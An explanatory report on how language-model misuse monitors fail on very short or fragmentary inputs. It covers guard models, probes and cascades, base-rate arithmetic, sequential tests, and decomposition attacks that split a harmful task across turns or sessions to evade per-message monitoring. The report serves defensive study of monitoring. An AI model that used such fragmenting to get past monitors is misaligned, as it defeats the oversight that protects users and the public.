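# Monitoring failures on very short and fragmentary inputs to language models

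## What do misuse monitors read, and what makes an input fragmentary?

A misuse monitor is a system that scores a language model's inputs, outputs or internal states to detect people using the model to do harm. Companies that offer models to the public run monitors as a second line of defence, because a model trained to refuse harmful requests still answers some of them. A monitor often has to judge a fragment, which is a piece of text that carries only part of the evidence about what its sender wants. A fragment may be a single word, one message out of a long conversation, or one harmless-looking piece of a larger job.

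Language models handle text as tokens, which are short words or parts of longer ones. The reply "yes, go on" is about four tokens. A turn is one message from one party, usually the user or the model. When the model works as an agent, running programs or searching the web, each tool result is also a turn. A session is one conversation, which the model can reread in full each time it replies. Sessions can be long. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) tested their monitor on agent sessions with a median length of about 19,000 tokens and a maximum of about 221,000.

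An account is the identity under which someone opens sessions. One person can hold several accounts, and a business that builds its own product on a model may send the traffic of thousands of customers through a single account. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an identifier that such a business can attach to its traffic so that OpenAI can trace behaviour to a particular end user.

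### The four kinds of monitor

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a monitor by three choices: which part of the conversation it reads, at which messages it runs, and how it turns what it reads into a score. The four common kinds of monitor differ on all three.

The simplest monitors are small text classifiers. One version counts the words in a message, gives rare words more weight (TF-IDF), and feeds the result to a basic statistical model. Another first converts the message into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. Both versions read only the text they are given, often a single message, and need so little computing that a provider can run them on all its traffic.

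A guard model is a language model trained to read a written policy together with a prompt or reply, and to label that text as safe or unsafe. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) compares much smaller monitors with Llama Guard 3, which has about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A provider can run a guard model on the prompt before the main model answers, and again on the reply before the user sees it. The categories in the policy limit what the guard model can catch. For example, the guard models that Pramod and colleagues tested had no category for prompt injection, where a harmful instruction arrives inside a document or tool result that an agent reads.

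A prompted language model does a similar job without special training. The operator tells it what to look for, gives it the text to judge, and reads its answer. Pramod and colleagues asked for a few sentences of reasoning and a suspicion score from 1 to 10, and for most models averaged five attempts. Such a monitor can read as much of the conversation as the operator is willing to pay for. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, estimate that using a model as capable as the one being watched to check every interaction could double the cost of the service.

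An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the monitored model's activations, the internal numbers that the model computes for each token. Because the model has already computed these, the probe adds little computation. Alfano and colleagues' probe has about 350,000 parameters, roughly 1/23,000 as many as Llama Guard 3, and it produces a score at every token of the prompt and the reply. However, a probe is built for one version of one model. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) contrasts probes with text monitors, which can read any model's prompts and outputs. OpenAI trains and tunes its probes separately for each model.

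Probes also differ from text monitors in how they get context, which matters a great deal for short inputs. The activations at the last token of a conversation already depend on the tokens before it, because the model uses those tokens to predict what comes next. Alfano and colleagues call a probe stateless if it scores each token from that token's activations alone, and stateful if it also carries something forward from earlier positions. Even their stateless probe gets some of the context through the model, while a word-counting classifier that receives only the last message gets none.

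When to run a probe is a separate decision. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026), a software library for running probes on live traffic, distinguishes inline probes from asynchronous ones. Inline probes can stop the reply before the next token appears. Asynchronous probes run alongside the model and add no delay, but they may raise an alarm after the user has read part of the answer.

Large providers combine several kinds of monitor. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a new system in which probes read the model's activations as it writes. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the text stops streaming while a separate check decides whether to block the reply. OpenAI uses this system for higher-risk cases. It also runs a two-stage scan on all conversations, in which a fast classifier decides whether a message concerns relevant topics in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity,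 and a slower reasoning model examines the messages that do. Kramár and colleagues studied a similar system, called a cascade, in which a probe settles the clear cases and a language model sees only the uncertain ones. The cascade could use the language model on less than 10% of inputs and still miss fewer attacks than the language model did alone. However, a fragment that the fast first stage rules out as irrelevant or harmless never reaches the more careful second stage.

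### From a score to a decision

Most monitors produce a number, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the number triggers an action. The action can be a block, a pause, or a referral to a slower monitor or a human. Suppose that a monitor scores 10,000 messages, 100 of them harmful, and that a certain threshold gives these counts (an invented example):

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
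|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

Recall is the share of harmful messages that the monitor flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false-negative rate is the share of harmful messages it misses, here 20%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages it flags, here 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. Even at that rate, more than half of the 179 flags are false alarms, because harmless messages are so much more common. If only 10 of the 10,000 messages were harmful, the same monitor would raise about 8 correct alarms and 100 false ones.

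Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate, so the right setting depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds by minimising a weighted sum of errors in which a given false-positive rate on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as the same rate of missed attacks. They were far more tolerant of false alarms on hard negatives, which are harmless cases that closely resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how a famous data breach happened. A false-positive rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which harmless cases it covers. With one fixed prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 0.3% of their ordinary short prompts and 14% of their short hard negatives.

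AUROC, which doesn't require a fixed threshold, is the chance that a monitor scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. It also depends on the test set. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), word-counting classifiers scored 0.96 to 0.98 on prompts like those in their training data, but one such classifier scored only 0.75 on reworded prompts. The activation monitors in the same comparison started at 0.998 or better, and one published design fell to a median of 0.62.

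AUROC also includes performance at false-positive rates too high for any service to use. On a set of isolated cybersecurity requests, Alfano and colleagues' probe had a slightly higher AUROC (0.962) than a prompted language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (0.953). When they counted only the region below a 10% false-positive rate and rescaled the result, the probe scored 0.867 and DeepSeek scored 0.893. The second comparison is more useful for a monitor that must avoid flagging ordinary users.

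In this literature, calibration usually means choosing a threshold that meets a target false-positive rate on one set of examples, then keeping it fixed. (In statistics, the word also describes scores that match actual frequencies, so that 70% of the cases scored 0.7 are harmful.) The false-positive rate can differ on other data. Alfano and colleagues calibrated their probe to flag at most 5% of the harmless sessions in a validation set. At that threshold, it flagged 5.4% of harmless sessions in their main test, 5.7% of harmless questions in the set of isolated cybersecurity requests, and 0.6% of sessions in a collection of ordinary coding work.

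They counted false alarms by session because one false flag can interrupt harmless work, and a long session has many chances for one. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of harmless messages and its errors were independent, it would interrupt about 40% of harmless fifty-message conversations (1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.395). Real errors tend to cluster in the same conversations, which reduces the share. Even so, a monitor that makes many small judgments needs a much stricter threshold for each one than a monitor that judges the conversation once, and a stricter threshold lowers recall.

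### Three kinds of fragment

The smallest fragment is a message of one or a few tokens, such as "yes, go on". The sender may be agreeing to hear the rest of a bread recipe or the rest of the instructions for a weapon, and only the model's previous message shows which. A monitor that reads only the user's reply cannot tell the two cases apart, however large or well trained it is. Published results on "short" inputs rarely concern anything this small. Kramár and colleagues count any attack prompt under 10,000 tokens as short, and their example of one is a complete question that makes its purpose clear.

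A single turn of a longer conversation can be a fragment even if it is a full paragraph long. OpenAI tests its models on conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no one message reveals what the user may intend, though the whole conversation can make it clear. Kramár and colleagues built test conversations on cybersecurity that begin innocently or ambiguously and become openly malicious after several turns. They also included hard negatives, which develop in a similar way but never turn malicious. Without these, a monitor could score well by flagging anyone who discusses security at length.

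Finally, an input can be fragmentary because it is one request in a task spread over separate sessions. Splitting a harmful task into requests that each look harmless is called decomposition. Pramod and colleagues formally define it as using requests that together suffice for the harmful goal, though none does individually. In their benchmark, all the requests arrive in one conversation, so a monitor with access to the transcript can in principle put them together. *Magnet* (2026) argues that safeguards that begin each session with no memory of the last are a more serious weakness, because the goal then appears in no single conversation. OpenAI's account of cyber threats also includes users who combine permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools.

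Whether a text is a fragment depends on the monitor as well as the text. "Yes, go on" is a fragment to a per-message monitor, which scores each message on its own. A stateful monitor, whose score also depends on earlier tokens, turns or sessions, may have enough evidence to judge the same message.

The trouble arises when a monitor has less context than whoever puts the fragments together. Within a session, the model does this when it answers "yes, go on" using everything before it, while a per-message monitor reads only those three words. Across sessions, the person can combine earlier answers that the model can no longer access.

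Researchers can measure the gap within a session by changing what a monitor reads while keeping its task the same. Pramod and colleagues did this with the model Gemma 4, which they asked to rate the agent's actions in decomposed tasks. It flagged 78% of the harmful conversations when it read only the current message, at a false-positive rate of at most 10%. This rose to 94% when it read the whole conversation so far. The single-message version probably did so well because it judged the agent's behaviour rather than the user's requests, which are what define decomposition. In many of the conversations, the agent did something concretely harmful well before the final step.

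*NEXUS* (2026), a safety system for agents that use tools, gives a starker result. It caught none of 95 harmful turns when it judged each turn separately, but caught all 95 when it kept four simple records from turn to turn: what sensitive items the agent had exposed, what permissions it had accumulated, how often the user had tried something unsafe, and the running cost. It raised no false alarms on 25 harmless sessions in either condition. The sessions were composed for the test, with harm that only a record of earlier turns could expose, so the result illustrates the mismatch but does not predict performance on live traffic.

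Reading a whole session is not enough when a task extends beyond it. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* that standard monitors score one context at a time, so they cannot detect misuse that is visible only in aggregate. OpenAI runs automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations, and it may review an account whose activity passes certain risk thresholds. Both depend on linking related activity, and sometimes even requests from the same conversation arrive without the information needed to link them. For example, OpenAI's separate monitor for misbehaviour by the model itself reads some requests that have no lasting conversation identifier, so it can score each request but cannot join them into a sequence.

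## How much can any monitor know from a fragment?

A fragment helps a monitor only if misusers and ordinary users send it at different rates. The likelihood ratio measures the difference:

likelihood ratio = P(text | misuser) ÷ P(text | ordinary user)

A text that misusers send three times as often as ordinary users do has a ratio of 3. A ratio of 1 means both groups send the text equally often, so it gives a monitor no evidence about which group the sender belongs to. The ratio for "Yes, go on" must be close to 1, because people write it in every kind of conversation.

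The ratio of how often misusers send a text to how often ordinary users send it depends only on the text and the two groups. A better monitor can estimate this ratio more accurately but cannot change it, which limits its performance. Suppose that no message in a stream of traffic has a ratio above 1.5. Then misusers send messages from any set the monitor flags at most 1.5 times as often as ordinary users do, so at a false-positive rate of 1%, recall cannot exceed 1.5%. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that flagging the texts with the highest ratios gives the best recall possible at a given false-positive rate.

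### When misuse is rare

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is simplest in terms of odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. Before any evidence, the odds that a request is harmful are 1 to 9,999. An alarm multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio, 90% ÷ 1% = 90. The odds are then 90 to 9,999, or about 1 to 111, so only about 0.9% of alarms are right. In a million requests, the monitor would catch 90 of the 100 harmful ones and also flag 9,999 harmless ones.

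Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, works out the general requirement for a different problem, the tools that US courts use to predict violence by people awaiting trial. If a share π of cases are positive, a classifier whose alarms are right with probability at least α needs

likelihood ratio ≥ α/(1 − α) × (1 − π)/π

When 1% of cases are positive, a monitor's recall must be 99 times its false-positive rate for half of its alarms to be correct. When 1 in 10,000 cases is positive, that ratio must be 9,999, so a monitor with 90% recall could flag at most about 9 in every 100,000 harmless requests. Pollanen also proves that recalibration doesn't help, because rescaling the scores without changing their order leaves the same cases above each threshold, and therefore the same ratio. A stricter threshold lowers recall and can raise the ratio, but only if some texts contain evidence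 that strong.

Measured detectors can fall far short of this. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tests detectors of agents that an attacker has taken over. One detector has an AUROC of 0.879, but only 7.6% of its alerts are correct when 2% of runs are attacks, and only 0.4% are correct when 0.1% of runs are attacks. Both figures imply a likelihood ratio of about 4. The detector flags 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs but 38.7% of hard negatives, which are harmless runs that resemble attacks, so an alert is much weaker evidence on a service where many customers do security work.

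The assumed base rate matters as much. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether monitors can foresee a model's unethical actions, assumes a rate of 8%, taken from the share of user queries that are malicious. It calls a monitor informative if it misses at most 25% of the bad cases and at least 70% of its flags are right. At a base rate of 8%, a monitor needs a likelihood ratio of about 27 for 70% of its flags to be right. With the same ratio and a base rate of 1 in 10,000, fewer than 0.3% of its flags would be right.

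A cascade of monitors, like the one Kramár and colleagues studied, eases the problem because a larger share of the messages reaching the later stage are harmful. If the first stage has a ratio of 90, the second starts with odds of 1 to 111 and needs a ratio of only 111 to reach even odds. However, it must achieve that ratio on the harmless messages that the first stage wrongly flagged, which are likely to be the hardest.

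### Adding up evidence

A monitor that sees several fragments from one person can combine them. If the fragments are independent, meaning that within each group one fragment doesn't make another more or less likely, their ratios multiply. Starting from 1 in 10,000, the number of fragments needed is as follows:

| Likelihood ratio of each fragment | Fragments to even odds | Fragments to 90% certainty |
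|---|---|---|
| 1 | never | never |
| 1.05 | 189 | 234 |
| 1.5 | 23 | 29 |
| 3 | 9 | 11 |

In the table, every fragment raises the odds of misuse, but a real misuser also sends innocuous messages, which have ratios below 1 and lower the odds.

In 1945, Abraham Wald formalized this kind of accumulation as the sequential probability ratio test. *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (2026) credits him with both the test and its optimality for choosing between two fully specified hypotheses. As *Iterative Hypothesis Pruning and Distribution-based Early Labeling for Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2025) describes it, the tester adds the logarithm of each new observation's likelihood ratio to a running total, which is equivalent to multiplying the ratios. The tester accepts one hypothesis if the total rises above an upper threshold, accepts the other if it falls below a lower threshold,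 and otherwise keeps sampling. If the observations are independent, Wald's test needs the fewest observations on average among tests with the same error rates.

For a false-positive rate of 1% and a false-negative rate of 10%, Wald's approximate thresholds are combined ratios of 90 and 0.1. If each fragment had a ratio of 1.5, the combined ratio would reach the upper threshold after 12 messages. But a combined ratio of 90 is the same strength as the single alarm in the base-rate example, so about 99% of the people the test flags would still be innocent. The test limits how often it flags ordinary users, but it doesn't show what proportion of flagged users are misusers.

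Wald's lower threshold is also awkward for misuse monitoring, because it would clear a user who might turn to misuse later. CUSUM, a method that E. S. Page published in 1954, removes that threshold. Its running total never falls below zero, so a long innocent history doesn't offset later signs of misuse.

*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives each turn a risk score, converts it to log-odds, subtracts the average for harmless conversations, and adds the result to a CUSUM total. On three sets of multi-turn attacks, it had AUROCs of 0.908 to 0.915, while five guard models that judged each turn separately had 0.650 to 0.818. It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from adding up the scores, because each score already draws on activations computed from the whole conversation so far, and the system learned from conversations of the same kind. CUSUM did much worse in *Breaking the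 Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026), where it flagged 12.1% of successful attacks and 15.1% of clean conversations because single turns carried almost no evidence.

In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) use a simpler monitor instead of a sequential test. It raises an alarm the first time a safety score falls below a fixed threshold, which they calibrate to keep the false-alarm rate for a whole sequence under a target. They compare it with the sequential test in *E-valuator*, which Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) designed to stop agents that are heading for a wrong answer. That test computes the likelihood ratio of the entire sequence of scores and raises an alarm when the ratio reaches an upper threshold. It has no lower threshold. If the ratios are exact, setting the alarm threshold at 1/α guarantees that at most a share α of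 good sequences ever trigger an alarm, however long they run.

Neither approach was consistently better on two sets of harmful material. One version of the sequential test caught more of the harmful conversations that people had written to provoke a model, while the simple threshold caught more on a set of single exchanges. The threshold raised alarms earlier on both sets. The quality of the score mattered more than the choice of rule. Recall was close to 100% with a scorer trained for the task, but stayed below 80% when the monitors used Llama Guard to score the conversations. Sadhuka and colleagues note that if the scores have the same distribution for good and bad sequences, no test based on them can beat guessing.

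Guaranteeing a very low false-alarm rate also takes a lot of data. Under the formula Schirmer and colleagues use, guaranteeing a rate of 1 in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 harmless calibration examples, even if the monitor flags none of them. Sadhuka and colleagues use a stronger guarantee, which must hold for 95% of possible calibration sets and would take about 30,000 examples. Schirmer and colleagues tested much higher target rates in one experiment, between 5% and 50%.

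Designers must also choose how much history a monitor keeps. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) compares detectors that accumulate the full history with ones that use only a recent window, testing both forms of the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, another classical change-detection method. A longer history can collect weak evidence that a short window would lose, but it also gives harmless oddities more time to add up.

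### When fragments are suspicious only together

All of this arithmetic depends on independence. Suppose an ordinary user has a 1 in 100 chance of asking question A and, independently, a 1 in 100 chance of asking question B. A misuser needs both answers, so they have a 1 in 100 chance of asking both questions and otherwise ask neither.

| Questions asked | Ordinary users | Misusers | Likelihood ratio |
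|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |
| Only A | 0.99% | 0% | 0 |
| Only B | 0.99% | 0% | 0 |
| Neither | 98.01% | 99% | 1.01 |

Question A comes from 1% of ordinary users and 1% of misusers, so on its own it has a ratio of 1. The same is true of question B. The pair has a ratio of 100, but a monitor that scores the questions separately and adds the logarithms gets 0 + 0 = 0, even if it has each question's ratio exactly right. No threshold or weighting can fix this.

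Adding is still valid if the monitor judges the second question in light of the first. Among people who have already asked A, 1 in 100 ordinary users goes on to ask B, and so does every misuser. B's ratio is therefore 100 at that point:

log ratio(A and B) = log ratio(A) + log ratio(B, given A)

A running total can work if the scorer also receives the earlier messages. Schirmer and colleagues meet this condition by giving Llama Guard the conversation up to the current turn. A monitor that scores each message separately and then combines the scores may lose the only useful fact, that this question followed that one. If A, B and a question about the weather all get the same score, no later calculation on the scores can distinguish them.

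*TRACE* (2026) describes a more explicit form of joint reading. The monitor must make the strongest case for both a harmless and a harmful interpretation of the whole conversation, then rate how plausible the harmless one is. One test is whether a reasonable person with the stated purpose would ask these questions in this order. This is close to estimating the sequence's likelihood ratio, although the estimate is a language model's judgment rather than a measured frequency.

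Ignoring dependence can also make innocent people look guilty. Suppose a novelist researching a poisoning asks nine related questions, each with a ratio of 3 on its own. Multiplying the ratios gives 19,683, which would imply that the novelist is probably a misuser. But people interested in poisons tend to ask several questions about them, whatever their reason. Once the first question has revealed that interest, the other eight may add almost no evidence, so the true combined ratio could still be about 3.

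In *Moderation by Interrogation* (2026), a moderator questions AI agents on a social network and uses Bayes' rule to update a belief about their intent after each answer. As a practical compromise, it treats the answers as independent given the intent, although they come from one conversation, but gives them an adjustable weight fitted to examples. A weight below 1 reduces overcounting but cannot reveal a connection like the one between A and B.

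Reading A and B together doesn't solve the base-rate problem either. If 1 user in 10,000 is a misuser, someone who asks both A and B is still about 99% likely to be innocent. A monitor would need two independent pairs of this kind to reach even odds that the user is a misuser.

### The information-leakage argument

A person who splits up a task is also collecting evidence about whatever they want to find out. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025; first posted in 2024) builds a theory of safety on this idea. It contrasts two kinds of adversary. A security adversary tries to make the model produce a forbidden text, and either succeeds or fails. An inferential adversary wants the answer to a forbidden question and may be able to work it out from permitted answers, so a filter that blocks every forbidden text can still fail against them.

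The paper measures the harm by how much the adversary's belief in the correct answer changes. If p₀ is the probability that the adversary gives to that answer before using the model, and p₁ the probability afterwards, then

leakage = p₁ × log(p₁ ÷ p₀)

The first factor makes the measure depend on how confident the adversary ends up. A rise from 10% to 90% and a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold, but the leakage is about 1.98 for the first and 0.02 for the second (using natural logarithms).

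Glukhov and colleagues count a defence as safe if the expected leakage from one exchange never exceeds a limit ε, whichever question the adversary asks. They prove that total leakage over k exchanges is at most kε plus a term for the dependence between exchanges. To guarantee a fixed total, a provider therefore has to allow less leakage per exchange as the number of exchanges grows. If the dependence term is zero, for example, it can guarantee a total of no more than 1 by allowing 1/6 per exchange against an adversary with six exchanges, or 1/100 against one with a hundred.

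The dependence term covers cases like A and B. For example, someone can split a four-digit code into two random-looking numbers that together reveal the code, though either alone reveals nothing about it. Limiting what each answer reveals therefore doesn't guarantee that the code stays secret.

The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The provider can list the forbidden questions and their answers, and knows the range of beliefs that adversaries may start with.
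- The adversary can spread exchanges over separate sessions, so the defence cannot take earlier ones into account.
- The defence treats the same input in the same way whoever sends it.

Glukhov and colleagues show that the same limit also restricts how useful answers can be to ordinary users. They measure usefulness as the information a user gains about their own question, and prove that it cannot exceed ε plus the sum of two other quantities, taken for the forbidden question and adversary that make that sum smallest. The first is how much of the user's question would remain open to someone who already knew what the adversary wants to know. The second is how much the answer teaches the adversary about permitted matters. The first quantity is zero when the user and the adversary need the same fact. For example, a pharmacist who asks what dose of a common medicine is dangerous needs the same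 number as a poisoner. Someone asking about bread recipes needs a different fact, so a strict ε need not make answers much less useful to them.

The trade-off is mathematically sound, but it applies to worst-case guarantees, which no provider described so far in this report offers. The assumptions are also open to challenge. Nobody can list every forbidden question, so the guarantee is harder to achieve than the theorem implies. But a provider can step outside the proof's conditions by linking sessions, which lets it respond to what an account has already learned, or by verifying professional credentials, which lets it give the pharmacist an answer it withholds from strangers. The leakage measure also compares the adversary's beliefs before and after using the model without subtracting what they could have learned from a textbook in the same time, so freely available facts count in full as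 leakage.

The paper's experiments support, on a modest scale, the claim that individually permitted answers can together reveal harmful information. From a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge, the researchers kept 744 that at least one guard model flagged. With a small language model limited to six exchanges, splitting the questions revealed more about the answers than a standard jailbreaking method did, and triggered the filters less often. However, choosing among four listed answers is much easier than carrying out a harmful project, and subject experts had not considered the questions themselves to be dangerous knowledge.

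### Are real fragments perfectly innocent?

The hardest cases above need fragments with a ratio of exactly 1, which are probably uncommon. Decomposition doesn't require them, because a request that can't achieve the harmful goal by itself can still be five times as common among misusers as among other users.

Some tasks are also hard to split. Glukhov and colleagues found that purely factual questions often had no useful parts, so the model's sub-question just repeated the original. Splitting also failed for questions about a specific piece of code, because the small model removed the code and nobody could answer the sub-questions without it.

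When the model is an agent, its actions provide further evidence. In one test conversation from Pramod and colleagues, the agent drafts a password-stealing email at message 14 and commits to sending it at message 25. It doesn't commit to the final goal, mailing the stolen data to the attacker, until message 67. A monitor doesn't need to infer that goal to detect that something is wrong at message 25. Across the study's decomposed tasks, the agent took a median of 10 messages to get from its first harmful commitment to completing the goal.

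Their single-message monitor had 78% recall at a false-positive rate of at most 10%, which gives a likelihood ratio of at least 7.8, well above the 1 of an uninformative flag. But if 1 conversation in 10,000 were harmful, the ratio would have to be 9,999 for half of all flags to be correct. A ratio of 7.8 would mean about 1,280 false alarms for every correct one. Evidence of that strength can justify a closer look by a slower monitor, but not blocking the user.

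Weak evidence is also hard to measure. A misuser who doesn't know exactly how often ordinary people ask each question will probably leave some statistical trace, perhaps a ratio of 1.05 per fragment. A monitor could in principle reach even odds after 189 such fragments. But this requires knowing that the ratio is 1.05 rather than 1, which takes many confirmed examples of misuse, and these are scarce. If the true ratio is 1, the monitor will put an ordinary user at even odds after the same 189 fragments.

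## How do guard models judge a single token or word?

A single word is rarely strong evidence of misuse, so a monitor's score for one should stay close to its score for no text at all. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran a small test of this in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. They gave six guard models a prompt containing only a space, then one containing only the word "unsafe", and recorded the probability each model gave to the label "safe".

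A guard model gives a score even when the message is empty, because its input also includes a written policy. This score is the model's default, and it depends only on the policy and the model's training.

| Guard model | "Safe" for a space | "Safe" for the word "unsafe" | Odds of "unsafe" multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 75.5% | 18.2% | 14 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 98.9% | 83.5% | 18 |
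| Llama Guard 3 | 90.5% | 53.1% | 8 |
| Aegis Guard Defensive | 29.4% | 9.5% | 4 |
| Aegis Guard Permissive | 53.1% | 16.5% | 6 |
| WildGuard | 99.5% | 92.0% | 17 |

The percentages are Liu and colleagues' results, and the last column is derived from them. They conclude that one word without context can make many guard models confidently predict "unsafe". With a cut-off of 50%, three of the six models predicted "unsafe" for the word, but one of them, Aegis Guard Defensive, had already classified the blank input as unsafe.

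Llama Guard 2 and WildGuard still classified the word "unsafe" as safe, but it raised their odds of harm more than any other model's. They kept the right verdict only because they rated the blank input almost certainly safe. If WildGuard's scores were accurate, "unsafe" would be about 17 times as common among harmful prompts as among harmless ones. Nobody has measured the true ratio, but a person who types only that word has not asked for anything. The increase would also matter to an operator who flagged every input that WildGuard rated at least 5% likely to be harmful, because that threshold would block the word but allow the blank input.

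"Unsafe" is an awkward test word because the Llama Guard and Aegis models answer with "safe" or "unsafe". Language models often repeat words from their input, so copying may explain some of the drop. WildGuard provides a partial check because it answers yes or no to whether a request is harmful. Its odds still rose 17-fold, so copying is probably not the whole explanation. A better test would add the word "safe", neutral words such as "table", and alarming words that are not labels. With one word per model, the experiment shows that the weakness exists but not how common it is.

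### When the reply is blank

A guard model that judges a reply normally also reads the user's prompt, because the same words can be harmless or dangerous depending on the request. But an empty reply is harmless after any prompt. Liu and colleagues took 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts from a public benchmark, replaced every reply with a space, and ran three versions of Llama Guard on the results to classify the replies.

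| Guard model | Average "safe" after safe prompts | Average "safe" after unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 62.1% | 29.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 63.0% | 21.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 62.9% | 16.4% |

The models were largely classifying the prompt, although the instructions asked about the reply. The newest version was the most affected. When both the prompt and the reply were blank, Llama Guard 2 and 3 rated the reply about 99% safe, and even safe prompts lowered those scores.

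Later models have the same fault on replies of ordinary length. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) paired each of 250 safe replies with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. With the unsafe prompt, the share of replies flagged rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard, 21 for Llama Guard 3 and 13 for Llama Guard 4. The share barely changed for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use separate instructions for judging prompts and replies. NemoGuard was also close to the best models at detecting harm in the same study, so its stable result was not due to never flagging anything.

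Training data can teach a guard model to rely too little on the reply. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026) describes a guard model that updates its score after every token of a reply. In its first training set, 98% of the unsafe replies were harmful from the first token, so the model could do well by judging the prompt and mostly ignoring the reply. In a test on 332 pairs, each containing a safe and an unsafe reply to the same prompt, the model flagged only the unsafe reply in 13.9% of pairs, both replies in 45.8%, and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the safe reply, so it had learned a little from the replies.

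In a later version of the model, the score at the first token of a safe reply averaged 0.59 when the model later flagged the reply and 0.24 when it didn't. A single token gives the model hardly anything to judge, so most of that gap must come from the prompt. Further training on matched safe and unsafe replies, followed by averaging the old and new models, cut false positives on six benchmarks from 1,465 to 912.

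The rule that turns token scores into a decision can also cause a monitor to miss short harmful replies. Some systems require several high scores in a row so that one odd token doesn't stop a reply. A system that requires three high scores can never flag a two-token reply, even if those two tokens name the missing ingredient of a poison. Lenin and colleagues therefore let their English model act on one token with a score of at least 0.975, or on two consecutive tokens with scores of at least 0.70. Their multilingual model still requires three tokens. They point out that ordinary benchmarks hide this kind of failure because they contain few very short harmful replies.

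### Correcting the default score

Aegis Guard Defensive gave a blank prompt a 71% chance of being unsafe. One possible remedy is contextual calibration, which Zihao Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2021 for language models in general. It measures this default and removes it without labelled examples. The operator runs the model on a content-free input such as a space, divides each label's probability on a real input by its probability on the content-free input, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

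Suppose that Aegis Guard Defensive rates a message 0.40 safe and 0.60 unsafe. Its scores for a space were 0.294 and 0.706, so:

- safe: 0.40 ÷ 0.294 ≈ 1.36
- unsafe: 0.60 ÷ 0.706 ≈ 0.85
- corrected probability of safe: 1.36 ÷ (1.36 + 0.85) ≈ 0.62

The verdict changes from unsafe to safe, because the model found the message less suspicious than a blank.

Liu and colleagues measured the effect with expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and accuracy. A model that is right 70% of the time when it is 90% confident has a gap of 20 points. They used seven sets of prompts, including ToxicChat, in which 87% are harmless, and HarmBench, in which all are harmful.

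| Guard model | Average error, before → after | ToxicChat | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5% → 25.8% | 11.0% → 7.4% | 68.1% → 65.1% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9% → 20.0% | 15.9% → 22.8% | 30.3% → 14.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1% → 15.4% | 14.5% → 21.7% | 8.8% → 4.5% |
| Aegis Guard Defensive | 22.7% → 21.7% | 20.5% → 9.5% | 50.5% → 58.7% |
| Aegis Guard Permissive | 22.0% → 21.8% | 8.2% → 9.2% | 59.4% → 58.5% |
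| WildGuard | 14.4% → 24.1% | 19.8% → 39.0% | 6.3% → 0.1% |

The average error fell by between 0.2 and 2.9 points for five of the six models, but WildGuard's rose by almost 10 because the method assumes that a blank is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. WildGuard rates a blank 99.5% safe, so the correction pushes all its other scores strongly towards "unsafe". A prompt that it rated 99% safe comes out at only 33%. This greatly increases the error on ToxicChat and greatly reduces it on HarmBench, where "unsafe" is always the right answer. The correction pushes Aegis Guard Defensive's scores towards "safe", which reverses the effects on the two benchmarks.

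The small average gains are weak evidence for using the method on live traffic. The average counts all seven benchmarks equally, and two of them contain no harmless prompts. On a real service nearly every message is harmless, so WildGuard's default is much closer to the real proportion than an even split is.

The correction would also make the one-word problem worse at a 50% cut-off. All six models would classify the word "unsafe" as unsafe, with probabilities from 80% to 95%. The correction would change nothing for an operator who chooses a threshold from data, because it keeps the scores in the same order.

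Contextual calibration did worse on replies, where it increased the average error of seven of the nine models tested. Temperature scaling, which softens or sharpens all of a model's scores by the same factor, reduced the error for eight of the nine. But it never changes which label scores higher, so it can't correct a wrong verdict at a 50% cut-off.

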